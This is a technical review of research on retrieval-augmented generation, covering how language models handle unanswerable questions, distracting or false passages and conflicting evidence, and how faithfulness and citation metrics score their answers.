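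*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The search covered the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025, and the answers to 300 of the questions came from pages created later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call the second reply a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention, since an old wiki can't show that something doesn't exist today.

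The table gives average percentages over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. For the last column, the model could request up to two more rounds of search.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
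| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

Here retrieval made models much better at recognizing questions they couldn't answer. This is compatible with the falling abstention rates in *Sufficient Context* because those rates combine answerable and unanswerable questions. A list of every other kind of horse armor may also make it easier to notice that the answer is missing. But after one search, the models still guessed at about 30% of the unanswerable questions.

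Further searches reversed part of the improvement and added almost nothing to accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. The extra rounds also changed the instructions and lengthened the prompt, so the experiment can't show which change caused the reversal.

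After one search, the models correctly abstained on between 13.0% (Qwen3-Next) and 87.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning) of the unanswerable questions. Gemini's high rate partly reflects a general readiness to decline, since it also declined a fifth of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning had a better balance, abstaining on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. Larger models answered more accurately, but Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct abstention and either size or release date. With 27 models, they could have detected only a fairly strong link. The commercial models were mostly small, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

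Models are much better at recognizing unanswerable questions when the passages are irrelevant to the question. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave three models five irrelevant documents per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognized more than 99% of the questions as unanswerable from the documents, and GPT-5 nano recognized 94%. In *DeclineCraft*, the same three models abstained correctly on 77.7%, 83.3% and 59.0% of unanswerable questions after one search. The tests differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that related passages are harder for models to handle. A firm that tests its assistant by pairing questions with random documents will probably overestimate how well it abstains.

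### How related passages distract

Irrelevant passages can also lower accuracy even when the prompt contains the passage with the answer. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) tested this on 10,000 search questions. They gave the model the passage with the answer, then added the highest-ranked passages that didn't contain it. For a question about the color of Napoleon's horse, such a passage might describe his wife's horse. Llama 2 7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly with the right passage alone, 42.8% with one of these distractors added and 37.8% with 18. Yoran and colleagues (2024) trained models on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages to make them more robust to irrelevant ones.

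Distractors are not all equally harmful. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to score them. They give a model the question and a single irrelevant passage, with instructions to answer from the passage or else output "NO-RESPONSE". The score is the probability that the model doesn't decline:

distracting effect = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

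A cafeteria menu would probably score near 0 for the question about parental leave, and a blog post saying that many firms give 12 weeks would score higher. The score takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate an answer, but it is also high when the model ignores the passage and answers from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore compare scores only between passages for the same question. Before scoring, they remove passages that contain or imply the right answer.

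The researchers tested seven open models on 4,700 questions from four standard sets. Some models were more easily distracted than others, but the most distracting passages were largely the same across models. To check that the distraction score predicts harm, the researchers then put a distractor next to the right passage and measured accuracy. They called a distractor "weak" if its score was below 0.2 and "hard" if its score was above 0.8.

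| | Accuracy with the right passage only (%) | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |

A single hard distractor lowers scores by between 5.9 points, for the 70-billion-parameter model, and 11.5 points, even though the answer is in the prompt. In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor, which a language model wrote for the experiment, says that many people wrongly connect the song with *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B still answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

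Better search can make the remaining irrelevant passages more distracting. In Amiraz and colleagues' tests, irrelevant passages near the top of the results had higher distraction scores than those further down, and adding a reranker raised the scores of those in the top positions. They attribute this to selection. A weak search returns some obviously irrelevant passages, which the generator can also identify as irrelevant. A stronger search filters these out, so any irrelevant passage that remains is one that even a good search system ranked as relevant, and it is more likely to mislead the generator.

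This isn't a reason for a firm to prefer a crude search, because the score describes each irrelevant passage separately, and a better retriever should return fewer of them. An employee is better off with the right policy and one hard distractor than with four mild distractors and no right policy. But the selection effect is a reason to expect a reranker to help less than its retrieval scores suggest.

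*DeclineCraft* reports a similar pattern. Across 12 models, adding query rewriting and reranking to the default search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 70.1% to 71.4%, but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8%. Keyword search alone had the lowest accuracy, about 66%, and the highest rate of correct abstention, 59.4%. Few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant, although rewriting and reranking together lowered correct abstention for all 12.

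### Does random text help?

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes rose when they added random Wikipedia passages instead of related ones. With the right passage next to the question, adding 14 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%. In a more realistic test with four retrieved passages, adding 15 random ones raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. The paper's claim of an improvement of "up to 35%" refers to this relative increase. Adding sentences made of random words also improved accuracy.

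Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results, then looked for the cause. In the original setup, the model was instructed to answer in at most five tokens, or to reply "NO-RES" if the documents contained no answer, and the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. The prompt also lacked the standard formatting for chat models. In their revised version, they added that formatting, raised the cutoff to 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option from the instructions. The table shows accuracy with the right passage alone and after adding 14 random passages.

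| Accuracy (%) | Original instructions and limits | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 → 61.0 | 81.3 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 → 67.9 | 87.0 → 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 → 72.4 | 85.7 → 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3 → 68.6 | 85.7 → 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6 → 52.3 | 87.1 → 86.8 |

The largest gain, for Llama 3, was an artifact. With only the right passage in the prompt, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by the instruction about five tokens. Random passages made this less common, so the score rose. In the revised version, random text no longer helps any of the models and lowers their scores by up to 2.5 points.

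The apparent conflict over whether irrelevant text harms or helps therefore mostly disappears. Related passages mislead models, while random ones have little effect once the test lets a model answer normally. Random passages may still help slightly in some conditions, since Qwen 2.5 improved from 76.1% to 78.4% under a third set of instructions. The revised experiments also added random passages only to the correct passage, so they don't directly retest the 35% improvement, which came from adding random text to ordinary search results.

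### Position and number of passages

The order of the passages can also affect accuracy. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models used information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information at either end. When Cuconasu and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 18 distractors, accuracy was 37.8% when the right passage stood next to the question at the end of the prompt, 23.5% when it came first and 18.0% when it was in the middle. With random passages instead of distractors, the pattern was less regular, and accuracy was sometimes higher when the right passage was in the middle than when it came first.

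Mazuryk and colleagues obtained nearly the same figures in 2026, but they varied the position of the right passage only for two older models, Llama 2 and MPT. For newer models, they kept it next to the question. The replication therefore confirms the effect in older models but doesn't show how large it is in current ones. In a more recent test by Trappolini and colleagues, accuracy fell and then recovered as the right passage moved down the list, which suggests that the effect still exists. Amiraz and colleagues tested both orders and averaged the results as a precaution.

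The number of passages involves a trade-off. *DeclineCraft* includes a test in which eight models received between one and ten passages per question. These are the averages:

| Passages retrieved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | 54.7 | 64.5 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions (%) | 58.5 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 52.4 | 49.9 |

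Each additional passage improves accuracy less than the one before, while correct abstention keeps falling. Going from one passage to three raises accuracy by 13.5 points and lowers correct abstention by 3.7 points. Going from five to ten raises accuracy by 1.8 points and lowers correct abstention by 2.5. The best number of passages depends on how many questions have no answer in the collection and how harmful a wrong answer is. For Llama 3.3 70B, ten passages gave barely higher accuracy than five (68.0% against 67.9%) and clearly lower correct abstention (69.0% against 75.3%).

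Results on other data also suggest diminishing returns from longer contexts. Joren and colleagues found that extending the context from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens hardly changed how often it was sufficient to answer the question. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) report in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that irrelevant information in longer contexts degrades the answers.

Discarding passages with low retrieval scores shortens the prompt, but it works only if the scores are informative. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3 8B on 13 datasets. On a set of expert questions, the share of answers that another language model judged consistent rose from 53.0% to 59.5%. On a set of financial questions, where the keyword search often missed the right passage, the share fell from 65.3%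 to 49.7%.

### Confidence after retrieval

A model that detected when its evidence was weak could at least warn the user. To test this, researchers prompt a model to state its confidence in each answer and compare that with its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A model that always states 95% confidence and is right 55% of the time has an error of 0.4.

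Models given retrieved passages are poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence doesn't match how often they are correct. *NOVA* (2026) reports average calibration errors above 0.4 for all four models tested, and describes anything above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. In *RefusalBench*, where many questions have a deliberate flaw, the calibration error was between 0.41 and 0.58 when models answered and between 0.23 and 0.52 when they refused. More than 73% of the responses had the highest possible confidence, although only 40–69% were correct.

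With overconfidence on this scale, the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose would seldom lead a model to abstain.

These figures don't show that retrieval causes the overconfidence, since a model may be just as confident without any passages. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context raises confidence, but they infer this from falling abstention rates. The *DeclineCraft* results are evidence against a general effect, because five retrieved passages made models abstain correctly more often in 38 of 40 combinations of model and setting.

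Irrelevant passages seem more likely to make a model surer the more closely they resemble an answer. In Amiraz and colleagues' example about the song, the passage on *Smokey and the Bandit II* gave Llama 3.2 3B a 97% probability of answering instead of declining. A passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films gave it a 2% probability. Llama 3.3 70B had only a 4% probability of answering from the first passage, so stronger models may be less easily misled by some of these passages. The probability of answering is not quite the same as confidence in the answer, since a model can follow an instruction to answer while assigning that answer a low probability.

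## Experiments with false, outdated or conflicting evidence

An irrelevant passage can mislead a model without answering the question, whereas the 2023 leave policy answers it with an outdated number. When passages are false, outdated or in conflict, the model has to weigh them against its parametric memory or against one another, and it can do that badly even if it reads every passage correctly.

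### How passages turn into a wrong answer

The simplest error is to adopt a false statement, as when the model answers "12 weeks" from the undated passage in the 2023 policy.

A model can also merge passages that don't belong together. Suppose the 2023 policy required a year of employment before any leave, and the firm dropped this rule in 2026. With both policies in the prompt, the model may answer "16 weeks, after a year of employment". The firm never had this combination of rules, and a new employee would wrongly conclude that they have no leave. A check that looks up each half of the answer separately would still find support for both. The model may also confuse groups of people, for example by saying that a contractor gets the employees' 16 weeks.

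*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example of merging. One search result correctly gave April 4, 2017 as the premiere date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, and another wrongly gave May 30. A model treated the conflicting dates as two separate events, answering that the season premiered on April 4 and "was released" on May 30, with a citation for each date.

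Finally, a model can fill a gap from parametric memory and cite a source that doesn't support the addition. For example, it may answer "16 weeks at full pay" and cite the 2026 policy, which doesn't mention pay, making the guess about pay look like part of the policy. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a related error, in which a model gives the right dose of a drug, 100 mg, but cites a document that lists 10 mg. A reader who follows the citation will then doubt a correct answer.

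### Passage against memory

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models give up a correct answer when a passage contradicts it. They generated 1,294 questions from web pages on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each model answered first from the question alone, then with an excerpt that contained either the right fact or an altered one.

The alterations ranged from subtle to absurd. Wu and colleagues multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names to three different degrees, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

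The table shows percentages. In the remaining cases, the model's answer matched neither the passage nor its first answer.

| | Model right, passage false: adopted the false answer | Model right, passage false: kept the right answer | Model wrong, passage right: adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
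| Llama 3 8B | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

Only the last two models overrode correct knowledge over 60% of the time, which is the paper's headline figure. Claude Opus did so half as often and was just as likely to accept a correction, so a model can reject false passages without ignoring true ones.

Models adopted implausible alterations less often. In one question, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when given no text. It answered 45 mg when an altered page gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the page gave 300 mg. This resistance to implausible figures therefore protects against absurd errors but not ordinary ones. Outdated facts, such as a leave entitlement of twelve weeks, are especially likely to get through because most of them were once true and still look plausible.

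Models also kept their own answers more often when they had assigned those answers a higher probability. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the share of cases in which a model adopted the passage's answer fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. This effect is modest, since even a rise from 0% to 100% would lower adoption by only 10 to 45 points.

Adding four more documents to the prompt reduced how often GPT-4o adopted false answers from 58% to 38%, but it also reduced how often Claude Opus adopted answers from correct passages, from 90% to 78%. Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more false passages than a normal search would return, so none of these rates measure how often users see such errors.

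FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues released in 2024, tests models on passages that lack the answer, contradict one another or contradict established facts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 1,000 of the questions whose passages contradict one another. An answer counted as wrong if it included the false claim. Supplying the passages, instead of the question alone, raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score from 26.4% to 38.5%, barely changed Llama 3.3 70B's (26.7% and 27.3%) and lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 31.0% to 21.0%.

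In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) tested whether a warning in the prompt helps models answer correctly when given false passages. They used three sets of questions and told the models either to follow the passages strictly or to treat them as possibly misleading and give the true answer. The table shows average percentages over the three sets.

| | No passage: gave the true answer | False passage, with warning: gave the true answer | False passage, told to follow it: gave the passage's answer |
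|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 70.3 | 17.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.8 | 30.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 35.6 | 78.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.1 | 32.5 | 81.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3 | 13.4 | 79.4 |

Even with the warning, the models were far less accurate than they were without the passage. Qwen3 32B, the newest of the five, was among the worst affected. It dates from 2025 and is much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may be less affected.

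### Passage against passage

Passages can disagree for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 web results each and had experts label how the results for each question were related. They then used a language model to judge whether responses handled that relationship appropriately. On a sample of 100 responses, its judgments matched human judgments 89% of the time.

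The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, responded appropriately. In the last column, the prompt also contained the experts' label.

| Relation between the results | Questions | Appropriate response | Ordinary prompt (%) | With label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | 78.4 | 90.1 |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them | 83.3 | 94.7 |
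| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36.2 | 87.9 |
| Outdated (62) or false (5) information | 67 | Prefer the current, reliable source | 74.2 | 80.3 |

The model did worst on conflicting opinions, where it often presented only one view or clearly favored one. The label helped most there, which suggests that the model can describe a disagreement but often doesn't recognize that it should. When Cattan and colleagues asked five models to identify the type of conflict, the models were right 53% to 65% of the time.

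The label helped least with outdated and false information, by about four questions. It can show that some information is outdated without identifying which source is. The web results at least included publication dates where available, but the passage from the 2023 leave policy has no date.

Ordinary measures did not detect most of these problems. With an ordinary prompt, 90% to 98% of factual sentences had support in the search results, depending on the model and setting, and 87% to 92% of responses contained the right answer when there was only one. Yet only 59% to 68% of responses handled the relation between the results appropriately. For example, a response can cite a real source for every sentence and still present an old figure as a competing alternative to the current one.

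Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that combines false and irrelevant documents with names shared by more than one person or thing. Asked what year Michael Jordan was born, a system should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, but leave out 1998, which comes from an altered document. Each question has 5.5 documents on average, of which 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6%, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen 2.5 72B 20.6%.

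The number of documents supporting each answer also mattered. In a separate test on 200 questions with two valid answers, Wang and colleagues kept one document for the first answer and raised the number for the second from one to three. The performance of Llama 3.3 70B fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less support. In another test, they kept one document for each valid answer and added up to three documents with a false answer, and performance fell by 46%.

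A model that favors the answer found in more documents is a problem for a firm with poorly maintained files. The old leave figure may remain in a handbook, an onboarding guide and a list of common questions, while the new one appears only in the 2026 policy. The model will treat the three copies as independent support for the old figure, even though they all come from one outdated decision.

These benchmarks rely on altered documents, which can be easier to sort than real ones. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a Chinese and English adaptation of *RAMDocs* whose documents followed templates so closely that fixed rules for extracting answers got a perfect score. After the researchers removed the telltale wording, a method that had beaten ordinary prompting did worse than ordinary prompting. Cattan and colleagues' web results avoid this problem, but they included only five cases of false information.

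### What makes a passage persuasive

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied what leads a model to favor one of two conflicting passages. They collected web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They then gave a model one paragraph for each side and recorded which side it took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model agreed with it, counting both orders of the two paragraphs.

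For four of the five models, all except GPT-4, paragraphs whose embeddings were closer to the question's had clearly higher win rates. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding a first line that stated which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

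People often treat references and neutral tone as signs of credibility, so Wan and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to relevance. Part of this conclusion is open to doubt because a language model wrote the added references, so ignoring them isn't clearly a mistake. The prompts also left out web addresses and publication dates, which a careful reader would want to see. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may judge differently.

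If the generator's preference for relevance persists, it makes retrieval errors worse. The retriever already selects passages by their similarity to the question, and the generator would then apply much the same standard. It could use an old page headed "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" instead of a formally worded policy that took effect in 2026.

### Inside the model

Some researchers have looked inside the model for the source of these errors. A language model computes each token through a series of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier text, including the retrieved passages, to the position where the model is writing. Feed-forward networks add information stored in the weights, so they are one of the main ways parametric memory enters the answer.

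Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied answers that contained unsupported or contradictory statements even though the passages were accurate and relevant. They used Llama 2 7B and human labels from RAGTruth, and defined two scores:

- The external context score compares the token that the model has just written with the passage tokens that an attention head focused on most. If their internal representations are similar, the model has presumably used that part of the passage.
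- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction of the next token.

Sun and colleagues found that in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average context score was lower for hallucinated answers than for truthful ones. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be *copying heads*, which pass on the text they focus on. The heads usually focused on the right text, but the model lost the information afterwards. Feed-forward networks in the later layers also changed the predictions more in hallucinated answers than in truthful ones.

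To test for causation, the researchers added noise to the copying heads and strengthened the suspect feed-forward networks, then measured the probability the model assigned to truthful answers. Both changes lowered that probability more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. This is causal evidence that the components matter for producing truthful answers, but weaker evidence about why hallucinations normally occur, since disrupting any part a task depends on will make the right answer less likely.

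A second intervention by Sun and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. When the scores indicated a hallucination, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks. This reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent", as judged by GPT-4o.

Later studies support part of the account. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object in *LUMINA* that Sun and colleagues never showed that their scores measure the use of passages or memory. Yeh and colleagues measured use of the passages by replacing them with random ones and recording how much the model's predictions changed. They measured use of memory by how late in the layers the prediction settled. They then checked that the measures behaved as expected, for example that the memory score was higher when the model had no passages. Hallucinations were again associated with low use of passages and high use of memory. *InterpDetect*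 (2025) builds on the same account.

The 2026 studies agree less with one another. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier text contributed to each part of an answer in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*. Unsupported parts drew less on the passages and more on what the model had already written. This fits the finding about weak use of context, but it suggests that the model's own earlier words are another source of error.

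Dassen and colleagues challenge the finding about memory. In two small Llama models, they found that the feed-forward networks were more active when a citation was correct. They suggest that memory can confirm what a passage contains instead of competing with it. Their versions of the ReDeEP scores separated correct from incorrect citations poorly, reaching 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Their own method reached 0.68 to 0.74.

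The disagreement may partly come from the different tasks and measures. Choosing the number of a source differs from stating a fact, and Dassen and colleagues measured the size of a network's contribution rather than its effect on the prediction. Still, heavy use of memory no longer looks like a reliable sign of hallucination. Weak use of the passages has more support as a sign, although for citations it was inconsistent in the larger of the two Llama models. The results from 2026 are also correlations, so they don't strengthen the case for a causal link.

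None of these signals would show that the 2023 policy is out of date, because a model that copies "12 weeks" from it is using the passage as intended.

### Whether to follow the passages

If developers train a model by always rewarding the passage's answer, it learns to repeat false passages too. If they reward it only for rejecting false passages, it can succeed by ignoring every passage, including the true ones. Wu and colleagues make the same point about tests, so theirs includes both true and false passages.

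The argument for following the passages is strongest when the model can answer few questions on the subject from memory. Suppose that 90% of passages are right and that the model would answer 47% of the questions correctly from memory, as GPT-4o did in ClashEval. If it makes no reading errors, a model that always follows its passages gets 90% right, compared with 47% for one that always answers from memory. A model that always picked the right source when only one was right would get about 95%, if the two sources' errors are unrelated. For questions about the firm's leave policy, the model has only the passages to use. If the model follows its passages, the firm can also correct an answer by correcting a document.

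Skepticism toward retrieved text is more valuable when the subject is well known and the sources are unreliable. A doctor who asks about a drug dose would want the model to flag a page that gives ten times the usual amount. People can also plant false text in a collection, and a model that always follows the retrieved text will repeat it.

Wu and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to its answer with the passage and to its answer without it, adjusted for passages generally making models more confident, and used the answer with the higher adjusted probability. Among cases where the passage, the model's memory or both were right, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. But the rate of wrongly using the answer from memory also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5% for GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 18.8% for Llama 3 8B.

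Cattan and colleagues had the model first identify the type of conflict in the evidence, then answer accordingly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, this raised the share of appropriate responses to conflicting opinions from 36.2% to 73.3%. On questions without a conflict, the share fell from 78.4% to 74.7%.

Jin and colleagues let the user's instructions decide. In simplified form, their method adjusts the probability of each token as follows:

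adjusted probability ∝ p(token | full prompt) × [p(token | passage) / p(token | memory)]^λ

λ tends to be positive, favoring the passage, when the user wants strict use of the passages, and negative, favoring memory, when the user wants the truth whatever the passages contain. Suppose the full prompt gives a false answer a probability of 0.7 and the true one 0.3. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 based on the passage, and 0.1 and 0.9 based on memory. With λ at −0.5, the formula divides the false answer's weight by 3 and multiplies the true answer's by 3, which raises the true answer's probability to 0.79.

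Combined with a rule that uses the memory answer outright in clear cases, the method raised the share of true answers to questions with false passages from 25.8% to 58.3% in models instructed to seek the truth. It also lowered their average accuracy on questions with correct passages from 81.6% to 78.0%. At those rates, the method improves overall accuracy only if more than about one in ten passages are false and contradict something the model has learned. When models were instructed to follow the passages, the method made them slightly more likely to do so.

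The method still needs someone to state what the user wants, and the employee who asks about parental leave is unlikely to do so.

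## Measures of faithfulness and how well they work

People can measure whether any of these methods makes answers more faithful by comparing each answer with its passages. This is slow and expensive, so developers usually have another model do the comparison.

### From claims to a score

In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) describe what has become the standard procedure. A language model splits the answer into short claims. It then decides for each claim whether the retrieved passages support it, with a brief explanation before the verdict. The score is a simple fraction:

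faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

For the second step, some tools use an entailment model, a smaller classifier that decides whether one text follows from another. Neither version requires a correct answer for comparison, so a firm can score its assistant's replies as employees receive them.

Suppose the prompt contains the 2026 leave policy and the assistant answers: "Employees get 16 weeks of parental leave. Adoptive parents get the same. The leave is at full pay. Employees must give two months' notice." The policy supports every claim except the one about pay, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75. Now suppose the prompt contains only the undated passage from the 2023 policy, and the assistant answers "Employees get 12 weeks of parental leave." The passage supports the only claim, so the score is 1.0, although the answer is false.

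The procedure worked as designed both times, because it compares the answer only with the passages. A low score shows that the model added to the passages or contradicted them, though the addition may be true, as full pay may be here. An answer with a high score may still rely on wrong or outdated passages, or fail to address the question. If the employee asked how long the leave lasts and the assistant mentioned only the notice period, that reply would also score 1.0.

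The score also depends on how the model splits the answer into claims. "16 weeks at full pay" scores 0 as one claim and 0.5 as two. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong page number. An abstention contains no claims, which makes the fraction 0/0, so whoever runs the test has to decide how to count it.

### What different tools count as an error

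RAGAS, the tool that Es and colleagues built, counts any claim without support as an error. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, also compare each claim with a reference answer, which lets them separate errors that the model invented from errors that it took from a passage. They tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. Their averages for the best system, GPT-4 with an embedding-based retriever, imply this breakdown of its claims:

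| Share of claims (%) | In the reference answer | Not in the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by a passage** | 60.6 | 32.4 |
| **Not supported by any passage** | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The GPT-4 system's faithfulness was 92.9%, but only 62.0% of its claims matched the reference answer. About 85% of the unmatched claims had support in a retrieved passage, so they would count as faithful. Some of the unmatched claims are true details that the reference answer omits. The two measures can also rank systems differently. With the same retriever, the open model Mixtral 8x7B had higher faithfulness than GPT-4, at 95.2%, but only 53.1% of its claims matched the reference answer.

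*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a small, 770-million-parameter model that checks one sentence against one document at a time. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that support a fact only in combination, then build a document around each pair. Removing one sentence of the pair gives a document that looks almost the same but no longer supports the fact. On a test of about 13,000 claims, the model was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 and cost $0.24 to run, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Splitting sentences into smaller claims before checking them barely improved GPT-4's accuracy and slightly reduced the small model's.

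Checking a sentence against one document at a time works only if a single document supports all of it. This fails for the question about leave at the firm's newest office, because the answer depends on two pages. Joining the two pages into one text before the check would solve this.

The software company Vectara uses its detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), for a public leaderboard of language models. HHEM gives a whole text a single score for consistency with its source. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) explain in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* that the leaderboard's hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that score below 0.5. The leaderboard also reports how often the model produced a summary at all, since a model could otherwise lower its rate by declining to summarize difficult documents. The task involves no search,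 so the results describe the generator and not a complete RAG system.

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, also gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three language models from different companies act as judges, because a judge may favor answers from its own family of models. They first reject responses that don't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses.

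| Tool | What it compares | What it counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | Each claim with the passages | A claim that the passages don't support |
| RAGChecker | Each claim with the passages and a reference answer | A claim that the reference answer doesn't support, sorted by where it came from |
| *MiniCheck* | Each sentence with each document | A sentence that no single document supports |
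| HHEM (Vectara) | A whole text with its source | A text that scores below 0.5 |
| FACTS Grounding | A whole response with the request and the document | A response that misses the request or contains anything unsupported |

Only RAGChecker would count the outdated "12 weeks" as an error, because it is the only one that uses a reference answer. The table also shows why results from different tools aren't comparable. Suppose each of a model's answers contains ten claims, and each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported. RAGAS would score the model 0.98. A test that fails a response for a single unsupported claim would pass only about 82% (0.98¹⁰) of the same answers.

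### Precision and recall of citations

Many assistants cite a source for each sentence, which allows a more specific check. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE for this purpose. It uses an entailment model to compute two scores:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation scores 0.
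- Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation scores 0 if the sentence as a whole lacks support. It also scores 0 if the passage can't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage.

These scores concern the links between sentences and sources, unlike the precision and recall of a search.

Suppose the assistant writes two sentences. The first says employees get 16 weeks of leave in 2026 and cites the 2026 policy and the general blog post. The second says the leave is at full pay and cites only the policy. The policy supports the first sentence but not the second, so citation recall is 1/2. Only one of the three citations is useful, the citation to the policy in the first sentence, so precision is 1/3.

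Gao and colleagues found that a program can get almost perfect results on both citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness. On one of ALCE's three question sets, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5%. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support.

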